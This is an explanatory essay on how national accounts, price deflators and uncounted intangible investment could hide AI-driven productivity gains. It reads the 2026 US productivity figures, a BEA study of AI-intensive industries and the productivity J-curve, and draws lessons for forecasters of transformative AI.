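# How mismeasured intangibles and services could hide AI productivity gains, and how forecasters of transformative AI should adjust

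## What productivity statistics count, and how AI gains could be missed

Productivity is the amount an economy produces with a given amount of work and equipment. Statistical offices calculate it from the national accounts, the tables in which they record what a country produces, earns and spends. Many economists and AI developers expect artificial intelligence to make productivity grow faster, and some expect it to grow much faster. If AI is already changing the economy, output per hour should be growing faster, so the official figures seem like a natural test.

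The test works only if the accounts capture what AI does. Much AI use so far has been in writing software, doing research, drafting documents and dealing with customers, and statisticians had trouble measuring such output long before chatbots. Coyle and Poquiz (2025), in *Making AI Count*, argue that conventional statistics would show an AI transformation only after long lags, because classifications, data collection and even concepts must be updated first. A few accounting rules determine how the statistics could miss a real gain.

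### Value added, final output and prices

The textbook chapter *Measuring the Size of the Economy* defines gross domestic product (GDP) as the value of all final goods and services that a country produces in a year. Only final goods and services are included, to avoid double counting. For example, a law firm might bill households $10 million a year and spend $2 million on legal databases, electricity and cleaning. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles the American accounts, would call the $10 million the firm's gross output and the $2 million its intermediate inputs, the things it uses up in making its product. The remaining $8 million is the firm's value added, which pays for its labour and capital. Its suppliers have value added of their own. Adding up value added across all industries gives GDP. So does adding up all purchases by final buyers, who are households, governments,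 foreign customers, and businesses when they buy lasting assets.

GDP counts only domestic production, so statisticians subtract imports from total spending. In *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) calculate that technology investment contributed more than one percentage point to US growth in the first quarter of 2025 before subtracting imported technology goods, and about 0.3 points after. Many of the servers came from factories abroad.

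These values are in money, so they rise when prices do. Nominal GDP is the total at current prices, while real GDP, which growth figures normally refer to, removes price changes. Statisticians calculate real output by dividing spending by a price index called a deflator. Suppose spending on legal services rises by 6% in a year and the deflator for legal services rises by 4%. Real output has grown by 1.06/1.04 − 1, or about 1.9%. Now suppose the service also improved, with fewer errors and faster answers, and that half of the measured price rise was payment for the improvement. A deflator with a quality adjustment, which treats a better product as more quantity, would rise by only 2%, and the same spending would imply real growth of 3.9%. Each percentage point of error in measured price growth therefore causes an error of almost one point, in the opposite direction, in the measured growth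 of real output and productivity.

### Productivity and the growth-accounting identity

Labour productivity is real output per hour worked. It can rise because workers have more equipment, or because they and their equipment produce more than before. To separate these causes, economists use a second measure, total factor productivity (TFP), which is the part of output growth that growth in measured labour and capital does not explain:

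TFP growth = output growth − (capital's share × capital growth) − (labour's share × hours growth)

The shares are the fractions of national income that go to owners of capital and to workers, and they sum to one. Using them as weights assumes that each input earns roughly what it adds to production.

Suppose real output grows by 2.5% in a year, capital by 3% and hours by 0.5%, with a capital share of 0.4 and a labour share of 0.6. Capital accounts for 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 points of growth and hours for 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 points. TFP growth is 2.5 − 1.2 − 0.3 = 1.0%. Labour productivity growth is 2.5 − 0.5 = 2.0%, half from TFP and half from growth in capital per hour worked.

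If output in the same example really grew by 3.0% and the accounts missed half a point of that growth, labour productivity truly grew by 2.5% and TFP by 1.5%. That half point is the measurement gap, defined as true growth minus published growth, in percentage points a year. The gap is negative when published growth is too high. If the missing output was investment, the capital figures will also be too low, which complicates the effect on TFP.

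TFP is the output growth that remains after subtracting the contributions of capital and hours worked, so it doesn't show where a gain came from. Coyle and Poquiz give the examples of Qantas, an airline that saved fuel by planning its routes with AI, and retailers that use AI to forecast demand and avoid running out of stock. Gains like these should end up in TFP, mixed with every other improvement in the economy and every error in the output, capital and hours data.

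### Four AI purchases in the accounts

The accounts record AI differently depending on who buys it and for what purpose. The paid cases below are based on Carpinelli and colleagues, and the free one on Coyle and Poquiz.

| Case | What the accounts record |
|---|---|
| A law firm subscribes to a chatbot for its staff | An intermediate input, which adds nothing directly to GDP |
| A household buys a personal subscription | Household consumption, which is part of GDP |
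| A model developer rents cloud computing to train a new model | Investment in research and development, which is part of GDP, if the developer's books treat it that way |
| A person uses a free chatbot | No household consumption |

Suppose the law firm pays an American company $100,000 for its AI subscription. The firm's value added falls from $8 million to $7.9 million, the AI company and its suppliers gain $100,000 between them, and GDP doesn't change. Any effect on GDP has to come from how the firm uses the tool. It may take on more cases, or it may need fewer people, who then produce something elsewhere.

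This gain may not show up in the national accounts. Suppose the firm now handles the same cases in 10% fewer hours. If statisticians counted cases, measured output per hour would rise by about 11%. But if the firm bills by the hour at an unchanged rate, and the price index follows that rate, its billings fall by 10%, the deflator does not change, and real gross output falls as much as hours do. Measured output per hour is then unchanged, even though clients get the same legal work for less money. Coyle and Poquiz argue that, in legal services and with chatbots that assess patients, recorded output may fall while results are as good as before or better. They call this "output-saving technical change", a term from the economists Hulten and Nakamura. Much legal work is also an intermediate input sold to other businesses, so the gain reaches final buyers only indirectly.

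Carpinelli and colleagues found no data on how AI spending divides between final and intermediate use. In January 2026 they assumed that final users bought a large share, because few firms outside the AI industry had yet adopted AI widely. As business use spreads, a larger share of the spending will be intermediate, and GDP counts only the effects of that spending.

Free chatbot use shows up least in productivity statistics. Coyle and Poquiz cite figures of about 15.5 million subscribers to OpenAI's standard paid service in May 2025 and an estimated 400 million weekly users, so fewer than one user in 25 was paying.

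Even the AI spending that GDP includes is hard to identify. *Measuring AI's direct contribution to US GDP* (Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak, 2026), written by staff at the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), reports that the American tables have no product category for AI alone. They group AI chips, software and research with other chips, software and research. The tables give more detail on industries that used to make up more of the economy. They distinguish three kinds of powered circular saw blade for woodworking but have one category for all engineering services. BEA could build a satellite account for AI, a supplementary table that measures one activity in more detail without changing GDP, as it has for the digital economy. To separate AI from the other products in its categories, it would need outside data, probably from private vendors or company reports. The 2025 revision of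 the System of National Accounts, the international rulebook that countries follow, makes AI a distinct type of software.

### Transformative AI, and why forecasters watch growth

The term "transformative AI" comes from the grantmaking organisation Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined it as AI that causes a transition comparable to, or larger than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. Karnofsky also gave a more detailed definition, which a system could meet in any of several ways, for example by doing the tasks behind most of the world's full-time jobs, unaided and at about the cost of employing people. Neither definition mentions GDP. Economists have since adopted the first one, and the *ETAI White Paper* (2024), from Stanford, adds that the transition would take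 much less time than the earlier revolutions did.

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the same organisation, gave a numerical definition of transformative AI in a 2020 draft report. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021) gives that definition as AI that drives gross world product, the GDP of the whole world, to grow by roughly 20–30% a year. Cotra explained the reasoning in the Future of Life Institute interview *Ajeya Cotra on Forecasting Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (2022). Growth rose tenfold with the industrial revolution, from about 0.1% a year to about 1%. The world economy now grows by 2–3% a year, so another tenfold increase would bring growth to 20–30%. An economy doubles in about 23 years at 3% growth and in less than four years at 20%. Davidson's own term, "explosive growth", means more than 30% a year.

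Cotra's definition is based on how AI systems could affect growth if people used them wherever that was profitable. Their owners might instead keep them for military purposes, in which case the growth would not appear. A system could therefore meet the definition before any statistical office had published an unusual number.

Still, this forecast is stated in terms of growth, which is one reason to watch growth. Economic theory gives another. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, review models in which machines take over essentially all work, and find that full automation of production would raise the growth rate dramatically and shrink the share of income that goes to workers. If automation on that scale is coming, one might expect its early stages to have some effect on output per hour. Davidson used economic growth as a check on AI forecasts in general.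 Strong grounds to expect growth of about 3% a year until 2100 would have ruled out transformative AI this century. Davidson concluded that there were no such grounds, even though output per person in the leading economies had grown steadily at about 2% a year for 150 years.

Productivity figures are also useful because they cover the whole economy, go back decades, and come from people who do not sell AI. A benchmark score shows that a model can do a task, but a measure like GDP is needed to show whether a great many people are getting more done.

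### The argument that the gains are hidden

A forecaster who expected AI to raise productivity, and who then sees a weak figure, might barely lower that expectation, on the grounds that the figure could not have shown the gains anyway. Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek's *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, the editors' essay for a volume of conference papers, comes close to this view. It says that GDP metrics were built for an industrial economy and "systematically miss AI's transformative impacts". The complaint has a precedent in the computer paradox of 1987, which the National Academies' *Software, Growth, and the Future of the U.S Economy* (2006) traces to a remark by the economist Robert Solow. The argument for discounting the weak figure has four premises.

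1. AI's early effects fall mainly on intangible investment and on services. Intangible investment is spending on lasting assets without physical form, such as software, research, data, training and new ways of organising work. British surveys from 2023 and 2024, which Coyle and Poquiz tabulate, are the kind of evidence that supports this: about 34% of firms in transport, storage and communication were using or testing AI, against 11–12% in construction.

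2. The accounts measure intangible investment and services badly. Firms create many intangible assets for their own use, with no sale and so no price. Government agencies often value public services by what they cost to provide. Quality adjustment works best for products such as cars, with features that a statistician can list, and less well for advice or care.

3. The error has grown with AI. An error of constant size does no harm to growth rates. If the accounts miss 5% of output every year, true growth of 3% still appears as 3%. If the missing share rises from 5% to 6% within a year, the same growth appears as 1.9%. The argument needs a widening error, and one that AI widened.

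4. The increase in the error is large enough to hide the effect. If AI adds one percentage point a year to true growth while the measurement gap widens by a tenth of a point, nine-tenths of the acceleration will still be visible. For the published figure to look flat, the gap must widen by about as much as AI adds.

If all four hold, a low productivity figure is weak evidence about AI. Forecasters can express the strength of that evidence as a likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable an observation is under one hypothesis than under another. If the accounts would look much the same with or without large AI gains, the ratio is close to one and the forecast should barely change.

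The argument concerns production, but some of what people say GDP misses is welfare, which national accounts do not try to measure. Coyle and Poquiz, who want statisticians to track time savings and other benefits to users, themselves describe the gap between welfare and measured output as a known limitation of GDP. A person who enjoys a free chatbot may be better off even if the economy has not produced more in the sense that a growth threshold requires.

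A weak figure could have two other explanations besides mismeasurement. The first is that the gains are delayed. Carpinelli and colleagues observe that AI shows up in national accounts first as spending, and that productivity follows more slowly as organisations adapt, redesign their processes and develop new products. Agrawal and colleagues describe a model with the same delay, in which managers are slow to change workflows that weren't designed to use abundant expert problem-solving. Delay can overlap with mismeasurement. In the productivity J-curve, unmeasured investment makes productivity growth look too low at first and too high later.

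On the other reading, the gains are small. AI may do some tasks very well and still have little effect on the total if those tasks are a small part of the economy's work. Halving the cost of tasks that make up 4% of all costs yields a one-time saving of 2% of output, which adds 0.2 percentage points a year to growth if spread over ten years. One of the objections to explosive growth that Davidson considers is that a few hard-to-automate tasks could hold back everything else.

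These readings lead to different expectations. If the gains are hidden, they already exist, and a measure without the faults of the accounts should detect them now. If they are delayed, such a measure would show little today, and the official figures should improve later as firms reorganise. If they are small, neither the better measure nor the later figures will show much. All three readings can be partly true in the same year, so the forecaster has to estimate how far each applies.

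## Reading the published productivity figures as they stand in late 2026

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) reports in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* that output per hour in American business was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. Productivity grew more slowly between 2007 and 2019, at 1.5% a year. The latest figure is weak only compared with what forecasters of transformative AI expect, since an economy on its way to growth of 20–30% a year would presumably pass through 5% and 10% first. Before turning to hidden gains, a forecaster therefore needs to work out how much growth there is above the old trend and how much of it AI could have caused.

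### The latest releases

BLS calculates its main productivity figure for the nonfarm business sector, which excludes farms, government, non-profit bodies and households and produces about three-quarters of GDP. Times of Oman's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports the figures released on 5 November. Output grew at an annual rate of 3.7% in the third quarter and hours worked at 0.1%, so output per hour grew at 3.6%. These rates show how much growth a full year at the quarter's pace would bring, and they vary a lot from quarter to quarter. Manufacturing productivity grew at a rate of only 0.3%, so most of the quarter's gain came from other industries.

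Growth over four quarters is steadier. It was 2.5% at the end of 2025, according to *Productivity Increased in Q4*, a reprint of the BLS announcement in the trade paper Used Car News. It was 2.2% in the second quarter of 2026, as first published in BLS's *Productivity and Costs* (2026). The latest figure, 2.1%, is slightly lower than both, in a year when AI models improved a great deal.

GDP has grown faster than productivity lately. It rose at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter, up from 2.2% in the second, according to BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). BEA's measure of total income earned from production, which should in principle equal GDP, grew by 4.4%. A month earlier, BEA had estimated third-quarter GDP growth at 3.4%. Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, attributes the upward revision to consumer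 spending and business investment, including the construction of AI data centres.

### From the published figure to what AI could explain

Spending on data centres raises GDP even if nobody benefits from the AI that runs in them. To separate that spending from gains in using AI, a forecaster can start from Carpinelli and colleagues' estimate of how much technology investment contributed to growth in early 2025. The forecaster should subtract only the 0.3 percentage points that remain after removing imports, since GDP already excludes imports.

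The third quarter of 2026 shows a similar pattern. US consumer spending and private fixed investment together grew at an annual rate of 5.8%, well ahead of GDP, while imports rose and exports fell. Part of that demand was for things made abroad.

Nonfarm business is about three-quarters of the economy, so 0.3 points of GDP growth corresponds to about 0.4 points of growth in business output. Subtracting all 0.4 points from productivity growth may be too much, because the productivity figure also includes the hours spent building and equipping data centres. If those workers produce as much per hour as everyone else, removing both their output and their hours leaves productivity growth unchanged. The correction is therefore between zero and 0.4 points. The estimate behind it covers a single quarter early in the boom, and investment has grown since, so it is worth checking a maximum of 0.8 points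 too.

The business cycle can also raise output per hour without any new technology, because when orders pick up, firms usually get more out of their existing staff and machines before they hire. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco publishes a quarterly TFP series, designed by the economist John Fernald, that tries to remove this effect. It subtracts estimated growth in utilisation, meaning how hard firms work their people and machines, from ordinary TFP growth. If ordinary TFP grew by 1.5% and utilisation by 0.6%, the adjusted figure would be 0.9%. Effort can't be observed directly, so the utilisation estimate relies on average working hours in each industry, on the reasoning that firms that lengthen the working week also tend to demand more effort and run their machines for longer. Because it measures TFP, the adjusted series also leaves out the contribution of the data centres themselves,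 which makes it a better guide to gains from using AI than output per hour is.

A cruder correction, which needs only labour productivity, is to average growth over a long stretch of the business cycle. BLS counts the current cycle from the last quarter of 2019, and productivity has grown by 2.2% a year since then. Growth over the latest year was 2.1%, close to that average, so there is no obvious cyclical boost to remove. The third-quarter figure alone deserves more suspicion. AI might make output grow quickly while hours hardly move, but a burst of demand does the same before firms have had time to hire.

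For the trend before 2022, the simplest choice is the 2007–2019 average of 1.5%. It excludes the pandemic, when output per hour swung widely as low-paid service workers lost their jobs and later returned to work.

BLS published its productivity figure when BEA estimated third-quarter GDP growth at 3.4%. BEA has since raised that estimate by 0.9 points. Because this is an annual rate, the revision raises the level of GDP by about 0.2%, or nonfarm business output by about 0.3% if all of it belongs there. In that case, with hours unchanged, productivity growth over the year would rise from 2.1% to about 2.4%. Revisions of this size are common. BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026) put second-quarter growth at 1.5%, and BEA now puts it at 2.2%. BLS accordingly raised annualized productivity growth for that quarter from 1.4% to 2.1%.

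The whole calculation looks like this:

| Step | Change, in points | Result, % a year |
|---|---|---|
| Published growth in output per hour, third quarter of 2025 to third quarter of 2026 | | 2.1 |
| Remove technology investment, net of imports | −0.4 to 0 | 1.7 to 2.1 |
| Remove the business cycle | about 0 | 1.7 to 2.1 |
| Subtract the 2007–2019 trend | −1.5 | 0.2 to 0.6 |
| Allow for the November revision to GDP | +0.3 | 0.5 to 0.9 |

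Productivity is growing perhaps 0.5 to 0.9 percentage points a year faster than the old trend, and AI may or may not be part of the reason. If the investment correction could be as large as 0.8 points, the bottom of that range falls to 0.1. The choice of trend matters even more, because the gain over the current cycle's 2.2% average would be at most 0.2 points.

### Whether AI caused the pickup

In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, published in November, Federal Reserve Board staff economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find that AI's effects on aggregate productivity growth "appear to be small so far", and that the recent pickup probably reflects factors that predate the spread of generative AI. AI's effects are easier to see elsewhere in the economy. Data-centre investment has surged, memory chip prices have climbed, and the companies that make AI models account for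 a noticeable part of the software industry's output. But most firms still use AI lightly or not at all. The economists expect large and lasting productivity effects, so their paper is better evidence that the gains are delayed than that AI is unimportant. Pethokoukis (2026), in *What the Federal Reserve Is Saying*, also expects AI to raise productivity and calls the paper's finding no surprise.

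Carollo and colleagues did most of their analysis by June 2026, before the strong third quarter, but their argument is mostly about timing, which one can check roughly from published growth rates. Productivity has grown by 2.2% a year since the end of 2019, or about 16% in total. Batten, in *U.S. Productivity Jumped in Q3; Unit Labor Costs Fell*, using data from January 2026, found growth of 2.7% a year since productivity began to accelerate at the start of 2023. Growth at that rate up to the third quarter of 2025, followed by 2.1% over the next year, comes to about 10% since the end of 2022. That leaves only 5% or 6% for the three years before, or about 1.8% a year. Later revisions raised growth in 2024 and 2025, so the true figure for the earlier years is probably lower still.

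On these numbers, growth sped up at about the time OpenAI released ChatGPT, in November 2022. That timing seems to count against the Federal Reserve paper, but the acceleration of 2023 probably had other causes. In a Census Bureau survey from 2023, 4.4% of companies said they used AI. If they were of average size, they would have had to raise their output per hour by about 20% in a year to add 0.9 points to growth in the whole economy. Another 14.4% of companies did not know whether they used AI. Even if all of them did, the required gain would be nearly 5% in a year, which is a lot for the first year with a new tool. Productivity had also fallen during 2022, so some of the growth that followed was a rebound. AI may have helped to sustain the acceleration in 2025 and 2026, when many more firms were using it, but growth in those years was not enough faster than in 2023 and 2024 to tell whether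 it did.

The Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson made the best-known case on the other side in the *Financial Times* in February 2026, arguing that AI's productivity gains had become visible. New data showed that employers had added far fewer jobs in 2025 than first estimated, while output had held up. He estimated that productivity grew about 2.7% that year, roughly double the average of the previous decade.

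The official figures partly supported this. BLS revised hours worked down for every quarter from the second quarter of 2024 to the third quarter of 2025 and left output unchanged, which helped raise average productivity growth for the current business cycle from 2.0% to 2.2%. But BLS put productivity growth for 2025 at 2.1%, not 2.7%. The economist Alex Imas had earlier written in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* that the gains found in studies of individual tasks were not yet showing in aggregate data, and he came to see signs of them after a large upward revision. But the downward revision to hours is not evidence about why people produced as much as they did. It only means there is more productivity growth to explain, whether by AI or by something else.

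The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) shows that productivity in that sector has grown much faster than usual, and much faster than in the economy as a whole, since generative AI arrived. The sector includes software publishers and data processing, where AI coding tools have had the most obvious use. It also includes firms that sell AI, and rapid growth in their sales can raise the sector's output per hour without their customers becoming more productive. The sector is also small. An industry that produces 6% of output needs five extra percentage points of productivity growth a year to add 0.3 points to economy-wide growth.

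Surveys of managers do not settle the question either. *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) finds that American executives report gains from AI, but that measurable gains lag behind the gains they perceive. *Will AI Investments Pay Off?* (Wells, 2026) quotes Brynjolfsson as saying that "we're creating the potential to have massive productivity gains", which is a claim about the future. It also quotes Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who looked at the tasks that AI models were meant to perform, as finding it "difficult to arrive at very large macroeconomic gains". Both views are consistent with a small effect in 2026.

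Productivity in other countries offers a further check on whether AI caused the American pickup, because firms there can buy the same models. American Action Forum's *Business Use of Artificial Intelligence* summarises a survey that asked executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia identical questions, in which 69% of businesses reported using AI. If AI caused the American pickup, countries with similar use should show one too. A pickup in the United States alone would suggest a domestic cause, or better use of the same tools. In Britain, the Office for National Statistics published its third-quarter estimates on 17 November, with separate series for output per hour, per job and per worker in a range of industries, as EconoTimes' *UK Publishes Third-Quarter Labor Productivity Estimates for 2026* (2026) reports. The figure comparable to the American 2.1% is the change in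 output per hour over the year. It is based on a first GDP estimate and labour-market statistics, so revisions to either can change it, as in the United States.

AI's visible contribution to American productivity growth is probably a few tenths of a percentage point a year at most, and it could be zero. This is a working estimate that would be easier to defend with a few more years of data.

### The BEA study of AI-intensive industries

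A more direct approach is to check whether the industries that use AI most have pulled ahead of the others. Highfill and Samuels did this with the official industry data in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts* (February 2026).

Highfill and Samuels first had to decide which industries use AI heavily. They used the Census Bureau's Annual Business Survey, which asks around 230,000 employers about the technologies they use, and counted any positive answer as use, even if the company had only tested AI. By that measure, 3.4% of companies used AI in 2018 and 5.2% in 2022, while the share answering "don't know" rose from 6.7% to 24.6%. Highfill and Samuels then ranked 19 private sectors by their 2022 rate of use and called the top quarter AI-intensive: information, real estate and rental, professional and technical services, the management of companies,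 and education.

The growth data cover 61 private industries from 1998 to 2023. Highfill and Samuels compared them with a difference-in-difference design, which measures how much one group's growth changed and subtracts the change in the other group:

yᵢₜ = αᵢ + γₜ + β(Dₛ × Postₜ) + εᵢₜ

Here yᵢₜ is growth in industry i in year t, αᵢ captures what is usual for that industry, and γₜ captures whatever affected all industries that year. Dₛ is 1 if the industry belongs to an AI-intensive sector, Postₜ is 1 in 2022 and 2023, and εᵢₜ is what remains unexplained. The coefficient of interest, β, is the extra growth of AI-intensive industries in those two years. It measures AI's effect only if growth in the two groups would have changed by the same amount without AI.

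The estimate for TFP was 2.1 percentage points a year, statistically significant at the 1% level. For labour productivity it was 1.3 points, significant only at the looser 10% level. Both can be reproduced from the averages in the paper:

| Average growth, % a year | AI-intensive, 1998–2021 | AI-intensive, 2022–2023 | Others, 1998–2021 | Others, 2022–2023 | Difference in changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
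| TFP | 0.75 | 2.01 | 0.47 | −0.41 | 2.15 |
| Labour productivity | 2.91 | 2.99 | 1.24 | 0.02 | 1.30 |

In the second row, labour productivity in AI-intensive industries grew at almost the same rate as before, 2.99% against 2.91%. Nearly all of the 1.3 points comes from a slump in the other industries. Using AI may have prevented the same slump in the AI-intensive group, but the pandemic could also explain the difference, since these were years of recovery and it had affected restaurants and software companies very differently. For TFP, a little over half of the estimate comes from faster growth in the AI-intensive group.

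That TFP gain came from slower growth in inputs rather than from extra output. Relative to other industries, output growth in AI-intensive industries was 0.7 points lower, though the difference was not significant. Purchases from other businesses contributed 1.6 points less to growth, labour 0.8 points less and capital 0.5 points less. We would expect this pattern if AI let firms do the same work with fewer people and outside services, but also if these industries were cutting back for other reasons, for instance after hiring heavily during the pandemic.

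Highfill and Samuels then tried one alternative, classifying sectors by their AI use in 2018 instead of 2022 but keeping 2022 as the year in which effects could begin. The only change to the AI-intensive group was that finance and insurance replaced education. The TFP estimate fell to 0.9 points and the labour productivity estimate to 0.55, and neither was statistically significant. A result that more than halves when one sector replaces another is not a firm basis for a claim about AI. But the estimated saving on labour was 0.9 points and remained significant at the 1% level.

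Trying a different starting year is a separate test, which Highfill and Samuels list among the checks still to do. It could matter a lot, because ChatGPT appeared in the last weeks of 2022. Generative AI can hardly explain that year's growth, so the study has only one other year in which to detect its effect. The comparison also depends on five sectors out of 19, and tests of statistical significance tend to overstate the strength of the evidence when the group of interest is so small.

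Even if the 2.1 points were right, they could not simply be added to national growth. The study compares AI-intensive industries with the rest, gives small and large industries the same weight, and does not separate firms that use AI from firms that produce it. Any errors in the accounts' figures for outputs and inputs also carry over into the TFP estimates.

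## Adjusting for intangible investment the accounts leave out

Suppose the lawyers in the firm described earlier spend 5% of their hours for a year building a library of prompts, testing a chatbot's answers against old cases and reorganising how they draft contracts. They bill 5% less, so measured output per hour falls by 5%, even though the firm now has something that should save time for years. If they had spent those hours writing software, statisticians would have counted the cost of the work as investment, and measured output would hardly have changed.

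Economists have worked out this argument for hidden AI gains in more detail than any other. They have also shown that the error can later reverse, making published productivity growth too high.

### Which intangibles count as investment

National accounts treat spending as investment when it creates something that people will use in production for more than a year. The American accounts have applied this rule to software since 1999 and to research and development since 2013. The 2025 System of National Accounts extends it to data that organisations collect for their own use. The United Nations' *Chapter 22*, a late draft of the new rules, treats data as an asset if someone records, organises and stores it digitally and it brings an economic benefit in production.

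Records that are by-products of other work do not by themselves count as investment. Santiago Calderón (2026), in *Toward Economics Statistics On*, gives the example of payroll data, which counts only if a company deliberately keeps or organises it for another use, such as designing better pay packages. The cost of analysing data does not count either. Arora (2026), the director of BEA, plans to include data in American GDP in the comprehensive update of 2028.

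The same revision classes AI as software. Strassner explains in *AI, Data, and the Update of the System of National Accounts* that statisticians will value purchased AI at its market price and AI that a firm makes for itself at cost, a method with its own problems. Rented AI, like the law firm's chatbot subscription, mostly remains an intermediate input. The draft chapter describes cloud computing that way, and in the United Nations' *Report on the Outcome of the Global Consultation*, the editors proposed adding AI computing services to that passage. But a software licence is an asset if it runs for more than a year or renews automatically each year.

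| Spending | American accounts today | 2025 international rules |
|---|---|---|
| Software, bought or made in-house | Investment | Investment, with AI as a subcategory |
| Research and development | Investment | Investment |
| Data and databases made in-house | Running cost | Investment |
| AI computing rented by use | Intermediate input | Intermediate input |
| Staff training, redesigned work, prompt libraries, internal evaluations | Running cost | Running cost |

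The items in the last row come from Brookings' *Counting AI*, which argues that firms must do most of this work before AI raises their output. Brookings also includes models firms build for themselves, but the official rules already count in-house software as investment.

Statisticians can still miss assets that the rules include. ITIF's *Data Is Not Oil, Bacon, or Gold* (2023) reports a study of European Union countries by the economists Goodridge, Haskel and Edquist. They estimated that official figures for in-house software and databases missed 43% of the employment used to create software and data, and that the missing part was growing faster than the measured part.

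### How much the accounts leave out

Most work on this question follows a framework that the economists Carol Corrado, Charles Hulten and Daniel Sichel developed in the 2000s. Their principle is that any spending meant to raise future rather than current consumption is investment, whether or not it produces a physical object. They divided business intangibles into three groups:

- computerised information, meaning software and databases;
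- innovative property, such as research, designs and artistic originals;
- economic competencies, which include brands, staff training and ways of organising a company.

For each type of intangible, a researcher estimates annual spending, decides how much of it has lasting value, removes price changes, and adds the result to a stock that loses a fixed percentage of its value each year. The investment then counts as output, and the services of the stock count as an input.

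Corrado, Hulten and Sichel found that the US national accounts left out about $800 billion a year of business spending on intangibles as of 2003, or about 7% of GDP. Brookings still cites this figure, although part of it was research spending that the Bureau of Economic Analysis has counted since 2013.

Subtracting the intangible investment that the accounts include from an estimate of the total gives a rough current figure for what they leave out. The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency, puts American investment in all intangibles at 15% of GDP, according to The Star's *UN* (2025). Santiago Calderón estimates that private firms and government together invested $875 billion in data for their own use in 2024, and that this would be about 32% of all investment in intellectual property once BEA includes it. The other 68%, which BEA already counts, comes to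 about $1.9 trillion, or 6% of GDP. Subtracting this from WIPO's 15% leaves about 9% of GDP uncounted. The true figure could easily be a couple of percentage points higher or lower, because the two sources don't cover exactly the same sectors and assets.

The new treatment of data could close up to a third of this gap, since the estimated $875 billion of annual investment in data is about 3% of GDP. But that estimate depends heavily on method. Santiago Calderón started with pay in occupations that produce data, used online job advertisements to estimate how much of that work creates data assets, and scaled up the result to cover equipment and purchased inputs. In *The Missing Value of Data*, Bhutani, Ordoñez and Veldkamp (2026) instead inferred the amount of data from how well firms forecast their own revenue, and valued it at about 1.5% of GDP. That is lower than the cost-based estimate,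 whether compared with annual investment (3% of GDP) or the whole stock of data (about 7%). Accurate revenue forecasts are only one use of data, which may explain much of the difference.

### Deriving the productivity J-curve

Growth figures can be accurate even when the accounts leave out a large amount of intangible investment. To find the effect on growth, *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) extends the growth-accounting identity to include these missing intangibles. The paper focuses on general purpose technologies, such as electricity and computers, which spread through the whole economy, keep improving and lead to further inventions. Firms that adopt one have to invest in new skills and processes before they get the full benefit.

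Let Y be measured output and N unmeasured investment, so that true output is Y + N. Let u be the share of N in true output, and let g stand for a growth rate. True output then grows at

(1 − u) × g(Y) + u × g(N)

On the input side there is an additional kind of capital, the stock of past unmeasured investment, U. Let v be the share of true output that pays for its services. Subtracting the contributions of all inputs from the growth of true output gives

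true TFP growth = (1 − u) × published TFP growth + u × g(N) − v × g(U)

The factor (1 − u) appears because the payments to labour and ordinary capital are a smaller share of true output than of measured output. Subtracting published TFP growth from both sides leaves the measurement gap:

gap = u × g(N) − v × g(U) − u × published TFP growth

Brynjolfsson and colleagues derive the same expression with the sign reversed, because they subtract true growth from published growth. With u at 3% and published TFP growth at 1%, the last term is only 0.03 percentage points. Leaving it out simplifies the formula to the output share of unmeasured investment times the growth of that investment, minus the income share of the unmeasured stock times the growth of that stock.

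In the first of two hypothetical cases, firms are investing heavily in a new technology but have seen few results. In the second, set later, investment has levelled off and firms are using what they built.

| | Early case | Late case |
|---|---|---|
| Output share of unmeasured investment | 2% | 3% |
| Growth of that investment | 30% | 3% |
| Income share of the unmeasured stock | 1% | 4% |
| Growth of that stock | 10% | 10% |
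| Gap, in points a year | 0.6 − 0.1 = +0.5 | 0.09 − 0.4 = −0.3 |

Published TFP growth is 0.5 points too low in the early case and 0.3 points too high in the late case. The late figure is too high because the accounts count the return on earlier investment as greater efficiency. Over time, the error dips and then rises, roughly in the shape of a J. A forecaster who adds half a point to the figures for 2026 for this reason must be prepared to subtract something from the figures for the 2030s.

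The simple formula also ignores how statistical offices measure capital income. They usually measure labour's share of income and treat the rest as the return on the capital they know about, so they attribute income from hidden assets to known capital. The correction replaces the growth rates of N and U with the amount by which each exceeds the growth rate of ordinary capital. If ordinary capital grows by 3% a year and published TFP by 1%, the complete formula gives +0.45 points in the early case and −0.31 in the late one, so the simple formula introduces little error here.

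The reversal is much weaker for labour productivity. Output per hour is calculated without subtracting capital's contribution, so the gap is u × [g(N) − g(Y)]. If measured output grows by 2.5% a year, the gap is 0.55 percentage points in the early case and almost zero in the late one. Published growth in output per hour is too high only when unmeasured investment grows more slowly than measured output. This matters because the figure most people quote, 2.1% for the year to the third quarter of 2026, is growth in output per hour.

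BEA's work on data shows that counting an intangible as investment can raise measured GDP growth while lowering measured TFP growth. Samuels, Santiago Calderón and Garner (2026), in *The Impact of Capitalizing Data on Productivity Growth in the U.S.*, recalculated American growth for 2002 to 2024 with in-house data as an asset. Average GDP growth rose from 2.20% to 2.28% a year, while TFP growth fell from 0.63% to 0.61%. Data capital contributed 0.15 points to growth, partly offset by smaller measured contributions from other inputs. The simple formula for output gives nearly the same increase in GDP growth. Investment in data was about 3% of output and grew by about 4.5% a year, so the correction should be about 3% × (4.5% − 2.2%), or 0.07 points.

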